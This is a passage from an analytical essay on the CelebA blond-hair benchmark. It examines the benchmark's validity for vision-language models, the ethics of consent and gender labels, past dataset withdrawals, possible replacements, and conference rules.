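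Seo and Han also grouped photographs with similar features into 20 clusters and gave each cluster its own constants. Ordinary training then reached 87.2% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds, close to group DRO on both. This fits the idea that different kinds of photograph need different cut-offs, although the validation set has only 182 blond men, or about nine per cluster.

### Models that have not trained on CelebA

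All these results concern networks trained on CelebA's labels. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, and can attempt the hair-colour task with written descriptions of the classes instead of labelled training examples, which is called zero-shot classification. Such a model has not learned the correlation from CelebA's training set, but it may have learned a similar one from pictures and captions on the web.

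*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) asked Qwen2-VL, an open model with about seven billion parameters, whether the person in each photograph had blond hair. The model answered correctly for 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women. *SpurLens* contrasted this with ordinary classifiers, which often score below 50% on blond men, and concluded that CelebA no longer challenges models like Qwen2-VL.

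Qwen2-VL was right about 81.7% of non-blond men and 74.8% of non-blond women. Non-blond women were therefore its worst group, and most methods designed for the benchmark have a higher worst-group accuracy than 74.8%. At these rates, Qwen2-VL would classify about 80% of the official test set correctly, while a classifier that always answered "not blond" would get about 87% right. Qwen2-VL would also label about eight non-blond men blond for every blond man it recognised, so much of its success on blond men could come from a loose standard for "blond".

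Hosseini and colleagues do not state how many photographs they used. The exact figure for blond men, 96.63%, could not come from the 180 test photographs, where the nearest possible score is 96.67% (174 correct). It would fit 1,690 correct out of the 1,749 photographs of blond men in the whole dataset, so they may have used all of it.

They also argue that CelebA's labels are noisy, and that in many cases where the model disagreed with the label, the hair colour is ambiguous even to people. Their evidence is a set of example photographs that are labelled blond but that the model classified as not blond. At the published rates, such cases would be only about 1% of the disagreements on the official test set. In nearly all the rest, the model answered "blond" for a photograph not labelled blond. Some of those answers may be correct, because when another vision-language model disagreed with the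 Blond_Hair label, Lu and Zhong's reviewers mostly agreed with the model. Finding out how many are correct would require relabelling the photographs.

Qwen2-VL misclassified 25% of non-blond women and 18% of non-blond men as blond. A model that used gender as a cue would produce a difference in this direction, but so would a model that did not use gender, if highlights or light brown hair were more common among the women labelled non-blond than among the men.

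The same model's high score on blond men did not indicate general resistance to shortcuts, because it did much worse on other misleading cues. On Waterbirds, it correctly classified 96% of landbirds on land but only 64% of those on water, although Hosseini and colleagues caution that the artificial pictures may cause errors for other reasons. In ordinary photographs from COCO, it recognised objects about 15 percentage points less often when the strongest misleading cue they had found for each object was missing.

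### Correction and scale in 2026

In *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and picks the phrase most similar to the picture. Their correction compares each photograph with reference images from every group. If the photograph lies far from a group's images, the correction reduces its similarity to that group's description.

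| CLIP network | CelebA, worst group (%) | CelebA, corrected (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 41.4 | 75.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 73.4 | 84.9 | 31.9 | 83.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.7 | 80.8 | 35.4 | 75.1 |

Before correction, all three networks scored at least 34 points higher on CelebA than on Waterbirds, so a new method has less room to improve on CelebA. The correction did not help ViT-B/32 on CelebA. Overall, the uncorrected networks classified only 81% to 84% of the CelebA photographs correctly, less than a classifier that labels every photograph "not blond".

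Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe the method as zero-shot because it does not change the network, but on CelebA it uses 128 labelled reference images per group from the validation set, including most of the 182 blond men in that set. A variant that infers gender instead of using the label did about as well on the two ViT networks and two points worse on ResNet-50.

The larger ViT-L/14 scored below ViT-B/32 before correction. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined the effect of size across 194 public models. Larger models tended to score higher on CelebA's worst group, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between score and number of parameters. The correlation with the amount of training data was 0.57. Because large models often have more and better training data, the paper also compared models that differed only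 in size.

In those 26 comparisons, the larger model scored 0.56 points lower on average, and it was better in ten and worse in 16. This is weak evidence that size does harm. If size made no difference, 26 independent comparisons would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time, and these comparisons are not independent, because they pair every size with every other size within 11 model families. If blond men were the worst group, a difference of 0.56 points would also be only one photograph in 180. Sarridis and colleagues do not report the four CelebA groups separately, however, and the results for Qwen2-VL show that the worst group can be a different one.

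Careful selection of the training data doesn't reliably help on CelebA either. Models trained on DFN-5B, a filtered collection of five billion captioned images, averaged 86.2%. Those trained on the smaller DFN-2B, also filtered, averaged 73.3%, below the 82.1% for models trained on a much larger unfiltered collection. The paper attributes a gain of up to 25 points to curated data, but that gain was on UrbanCars, a benchmark of cars pasted onto city or country scenes beside objects such as traffic lights or cows.

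Results on CelebA do not predict results on UrbanCars well. UrbanCars has two misleading cues, the scene and the object. Two of the best models scored 87.0% and 87.3% on CelebA, but 84.8% and 48.8% on UrbanCars. The highest CelebA score that Sarridis and colleagues list is 89.2%, for a version of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Group DRO achieves about the same score with training on CelebA.

Prompts also affect these scores. Sarridis and colleagues described blond hair with four phrases, including "golden" and "platinum blonde", and other hair with a longer list. They measured 75.8% for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP trained on OpenAI's data, three points below the figure from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues. The wording probably accounts for much of the difference, since adding or removing a phrase can change which hair counts as blond, much as a new cut-off does. None of the three papers gives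 CelebA results for the largest current models, and the largest model Sarridis and colleagues tested had 3.6 billion parameters.

### What a comparison on CelebA can still show

For an image network trained on CelebA, a comparison can show whether a method corrects the failure on blond men and how many labels it needs. The baseline should be an ordinary network with a tuned cut-off. In Seo and Han's experiments, that baseline reached about 83%, so a method that scored 75% or 80% there did less than tuning the cut-off alone. Researchers would also need to report all four group accuracies and the average at the same cut-off, because a method can gain accuracy on blond men by classifying more non-blond people as blond.

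CelebA is less useful for choosing a method for another dataset. Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K for the new dataset and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. On six of the eight datasets they tried, this beat the usual practice of picking the method with the best average over all benchmarks. CelebA's K is so high that it was never the closest benchmark to another dataset, so its results were not used to choose any of the methods. Bell and colleagues also advise against benchmarking on CelebA for a separate reason, its gender labels.

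A vision-language model trained further on CelebA's labels, as CLIP was in Parast and colleagues' experiments, can learn the correlation between blond hair and gender just as any other network can. CelebA is therefore still a test of robustness to that correlation for such models.

For a model that was not trained on CelebA, the score mainly measures how closely its use of "blond" matches the annotators'. Comparing its errors on men and women with similar hair is more informative than the worst-group score. If careful annotators had sorted the photographs by shade, researchers could test whether a model labels the same shade of light brown hair blond more often on women than on men.

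## Consent, harm and the case for retiring the dataset

Bell and colleagues ask separately whether a benchmark measures robustness well (validity) and whether researchers should use it (acceptability). CelebA passes their validity tests, but their "firm view" is that nobody should benchmark on it, because its gender labels could harm people who do not fit them. Another objection is that the people in the photographs almost certainly never agreed to be in a dataset.

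### What the official terms allow

MMLAB states on the dataset's page that it took all the images from the internet, does not own them and is not responsible for their content. It does not name the websites or the photographers. Users must agree to use the data only for non-commercial research and not to distribute it further, except for copies for internal use at a single site of their own organisation. MMLAB can end a user's access at any time. It releases the identity labels only on request, but an archived copy of the page lists them among the ordinary downloads, so researchers could probably once get them without asking.

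In these terms, the user makes a promise to MMLAB. The terms cannot provide permission that MMLAB never had from the photographers or the people pictured.

Users also agree not to exploit "derived data" commercially, but MMLAB does not say whether this covers a network trained on the photographs. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, found the same gap in other licences. They looked at 21 repositories of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of celebrity photographs with a similar non-commercial term. Three repositories kept the restriction, and the other 18 offered the models under licences that allow commercial use. Peng and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it does not concern CelebA, but it suggests that a non-commercial term does little to prevent commercial use of models trained on the data.

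### Copyright, privacy and consent

*An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) lists property rights, privacy and the autonomy of the people pictured as separate concerns. A dataset can address one but not another, and the fame of the people in CelebA affects each concern differently.

Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer or an agency, whether or not the person pictured is famous. An actor's consent to appear in CelebA is therefore separate from a photographer's licence to use the picture, and neither can replace the other. Some countries let researchers copy protected works without permission, so the legal position depends on where and how someone uses the data. According to the text file in a copy of CelebA hosted by DagsHub, a site for sharing data and code, the dataset's makers do not own the copyrights.

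The subjects' fame matters most to the question of privacy, because a published picture of an actor at a film premiere reveals little that was secret, and public figures generally have a weaker claim to keep such pictures from view. But CelebA also groups about twenty photographs of each person and attaches 40 labels to each photograph, including a stranger's opinion of whether the person is attractive. MMLAB lists face recognition and face editing among the dataset's uses. Someone can accept being photographed in public and still object to a dataset that helps software recognise or imitate them.

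CelebA may also include people who are not public figures. MS-Celeb-1M contains search-engine pictures of 100,000 people from a list of a million supposed celebrities. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, some of them merely had to maintain an online presence for their work. CelebA has a tenth as many people, so its creators had less need to stretch the definition of a celebrity, but they did not publish their criteria. Some of its pictures show two faces, and the second may belong to a bystander.

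Posing for a press photographer implies consent to publication, and perhaps to unwelcome commentary, but hardly to the photograph's use as training data. MMLAB's terms also don't describe a way for people to have their photographs removed. The complaint is weaker than it was for DukeMTMC, a collection of video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus. The people in that footage were going about their day, and *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that researchers used it without their consent. In most cases, celebrities at least knew that they were being photographed for the public.

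### The argument from gender labels

Bell and colleagues state their objection in two sentences and cite Keyes, among others, in support. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. The hair-colour task sorts people into two genders according to an outside annotator's judgement.
2. Using the task reinforces the view that everyone belongs to one of two genders and that others can see which.
3. This view could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.
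4. The benefits of the benchmark do not outweigh that harm.

The labels show that the task sorts people as male or not male. Keyes's examples of gender recognition in bathrooms and advertising give good reason to think that building this binary view into software can do harm.

The claim that benchmarking reinforces the view has less support. Bell and colleagues don't measure this effect, and doing so would be difficult. A student who sees "male" and "female" as two columns in dozens of papers could plausibly use the same columns in the next project. But researchers can also use the labels while rejecting what they imply. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* acknowledges that a binary account of gender "is not representative and can be harmful", and says that self-reported gender would be preferable. It is unclear whether such a note undoes the effect of the experiment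 it accompanies.

Bell and colleagues' conclusion depends on weighing harm against benefit, but they leave that step unstated. Without it, their argument would also rule out audits that use two gender labels to find unequal errors in commercial software. An audit's findings about a product that affects people can justify its imperfect labels. A benchmark for training methods needs only a feature correlated with the target, and gender is one option among many. The harm may be small and uncertain, but even a small harm is enough to outweigh a benefit that researchers could get from another dataset.

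Better labels could resolve much of this objection, but they would not address consent. The way CelebA's makers collected the photographs is therefore a stronger argument for withdrawing the dataset altogether than the way annotators labelled them.

### The case for keeping it

The most practical argument for keeping CelebA is that researchers have published scores on the hair-colour task since 2019, so a new method can be compared with all of them. But these scores are less comparable than they look, because papers use different baselines and sometimes different training sets. A laboratory could also restore comparability by running the leading methods on a replacement dataset, as Yang and colleagues did on existing benchmarks. The computing time this takes would be a burden for small groups.

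Another defence of CelebA is that its correlation is natural and involves people, and a researcher worried about unfair treatment of people has reason to test on people. This is the hardest part of CelebA to replace, but its practical value is smaller than it seems. When Bell and colleagues used similar benchmarks to choose methods, CelebA was never the closest match, so deleting it would have changed none of their choices.

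The objections to CelebA do not depend on the blond-hair classifier's predictions. Defenders can point out that nobody deploys the classifier, so its errors do not affect anyone's job, loan or liberty, but this answers only worries about wrong predictions. People whose photographs are used without consent have the same complaint whether or not the classifier is deployed, and the argument about gender concerns the habits of researchers. Benchmarking also keeps the files in circulation, where people can use them for other purposes.

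The best defence of keeping the benchmark is that it exposes unequal errors. The failure on blond men that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019 was a useful discovery, and it is easy to understand because it concerns faces. A later paper that reports 89% instead of 88% reveals no new inequality. New kinds of model may still fail in new ways, and testing them once on CelebA, as an audit, is easier to defend than requiring a CelebA score for every new training method.

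Researchers have not stopped using CelebA. In 2026 the papers that introduced SAGE, HSFM and POTER all reported tests on it. This shows that the dataset is convenient and that reviewers accept it, but not that anyone weighed the objections and rejected them, because there would be just as many papers if nobody had considered them. Bao and Barzilay, for instance, say they chose hair colour as the target to follow previous work. They give the non-commercial term in an appendix and do not discuss consent. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns that taking no position on a dataset's ethical questions "is still taking a position". If continued use justified a dataset, it would also justify DukeMTMC, which researchers kept using after one of its creators had apologised for it.

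### What happened when other datasets were withdrawn

DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were removed from their official websites in 2019, after an investigation by two researchers and a report in the *Financial Times*. The creators of DukeMTMC acknowledged that they had not followed the conditions of their ethics approval, because they filmed outdoors and released the data without protections. According to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), Microsoft told the newspaper that "the research challenge is over". It gave no ethical reason for removing MS-Celeb-1M.

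Peng and colleagues then checked whether researchers had stopped using the datasets. They looked at about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it, and recorded which ones had used the data.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or its derivatives | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 |
| Uses in sampled papers published in 2020 | 54 | 73 |
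| Original still available | Yes, from two archive sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |

Scaling this up to all the citing papers gives roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in the year after their withdrawal. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative.

Although the original DukeMTMC dataset had vanished, researchers used its data more often than the dataset still on archive sites, mostly through derived versions. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng and colleagues counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the takedown, at least 116 of which used a derived version. The most popular was a set of cropped images for recognising the same person across different cameras, which anyone could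 still download.

These figures show that researchers can keep using a dataset after it is withdrawn, but not that withdrawal has no effect. Some papers from 2020 must have been under way before the withdrawals, and nobody knows how many there would have been without them. Peng and colleagues also blame the continued use partly on how the creators withdrew the datasets. Neither team clearly told researchers to stop using the data. The DukeMTMC apology did not appear in official channels, and the MS-Celeb-1M website was left with filler text.

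*Multimodal datasets* (2021) is more critical, arguing that closing a dataset after an audit is often "a step backwards" because it leaves the underlying problems unaddressed. Closure can also obstruct research on behalf of the people pictured. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* used a derived version of MS-Celeb-1M, after Microsoft had removed the original, to study how being in such a dataset affects a person. A sensible withdrawal would still allow this kind of research.

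Withdrawing a dataset can influence people who never used it. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the audit that led MIT to take down Tiny Images, another large image dataset, also inspired ImageNet's curators to blur the faces in their photographs.

CelebA would be at least as hard to recall as these datasets. UCF, a university that does not own the data, has a *CelebA* page that links to a copy on the data-sharing site Kaggle, and there are other copies on DagsHub and Academic Torrents. MMLAB also distributes derived sets, including *CelebAMask HQ* and *CelebA Dialog*, which adds written descriptions. Withdrawing CelebA but leaving these copies and derived sets online would repeat the mistake made with DukeMTMC.

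Retiring the hair-colour benchmark may work better than retiring face-recognition datasets. A company can profit from a face-recognition dataset in private, whatever other people think of it, but a benchmark score is useful mainly because reviewers and readers accept it as evidence. If conferences stopped accepting new CelebA scores, researchers would have little reason to produce them, even if the dataset remained easy to download.

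### What could replace it

No substitute keeps everything that CelebA offers.

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs taken with consent, such as FHIBE | Real faces, with information from the people themselves | A large training set, the strong correlation and probably enough blond men |
| Generated faces | Faces, and as many blond men as the test needs | A natural correlation, and certainty that no one's photographs were used without consent |
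| Chest X-rays, such as CheXpert | A natural correlation and a task that matters to people | Faces, and labels that a non-specialist can check |
| Birds on pasted backgrounds, such as Waterbirds and Citybirds | A known misleading feature and balanced test groups | People and a natural correlation |

Sony AI released FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, in 2025. It has about 10,000 photographs of some 2,000 people, who consented and were paid. If blond men were as common in it as in CelebA, it would have about 86 photographs of them, fewer than half as many as CelebA's test set. They are probably rarer, because the participants come from around 80 countries. FHIBE is therefore better suited to auditing a finished model than to reproducing the hair-colour task. A larger collection of the same kind would be expensive, and if only big companies could afford to build one, they would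 decide what it contained.

Generated faces would suit experiments that change only the signs of gender. But a program that generates faces has to learn from photographs of real people, and the face-editing program that Cohen and colleagues used had learned partly from CelebA. Using generated faces may therefore still raise the question of consent for the people in the training photographs, and the generated faces can also reproduce the link between blond hair and femininity.

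CheXpert comes closest to replacing CelebA as a test of training methods. In the evaluation by Bell and colleagues, the best method reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.1% on CheXpert, compared with 87.8% on CelebA, so CheXpert leaves more room for improvement. When they used only CheXpert results to choose a method for CelebA, that method scored 87.4% on CelebA, less than half a point below the best available. However, several methods score about 87% on CelebA, so a researcher would very likely choose one of them anyway. CheXpert's X-rays are also patients' medical data, which raises separate consent questions.

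Bird photographs avoid these questions almost entirely, but the networks that researchers test on Waterbirds have usually been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains pictures of people. *Automating Ambiguity* mentions PASS, an image dataset without people, which could replace ImageNet for pretraining. A paper could then report one natural and one artificial correlation without using any faces.

### What conferences ask

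NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist on ethics and reproducibility. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* includes the full 2024 version, which requires little of a paper that uses CelebA.

The checklist covers consent under "new assets", meaning data that a paper releases. *Mind the Graph* released none, so it answered "not applicable". It gave the same answer to the question about research with human subjects, although its experiments used thousands of photographs of people. Under the checklist, authors who use existing datasets should credit the creators and respect the licence. For scraped data, they should also give the source's copyright and terms of service. No user of CelebA can do this, because MMLAB names no source beyond the internet.

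The conference's code of ethics addresses withdrawn datasets. The researchers confirmed that they had followed the code and explained that they had used no banned datasets. This is accurate, since MMLAB still offers CelebA for download. A rule against banned datasets does not apply to CelebA unless its makers withdraw it or a conference bans it.

Peng and colleagues proposed requiring researchers to list and justify the datasets used in each paper, which could begin before any decision about retiring CelebA. Researchers who chose CelebA could still cite comparability or the need for a natural correlation, but they would have to explain why CheXpert or Waterbirds would be unsuitable, and reviewers could disagree.
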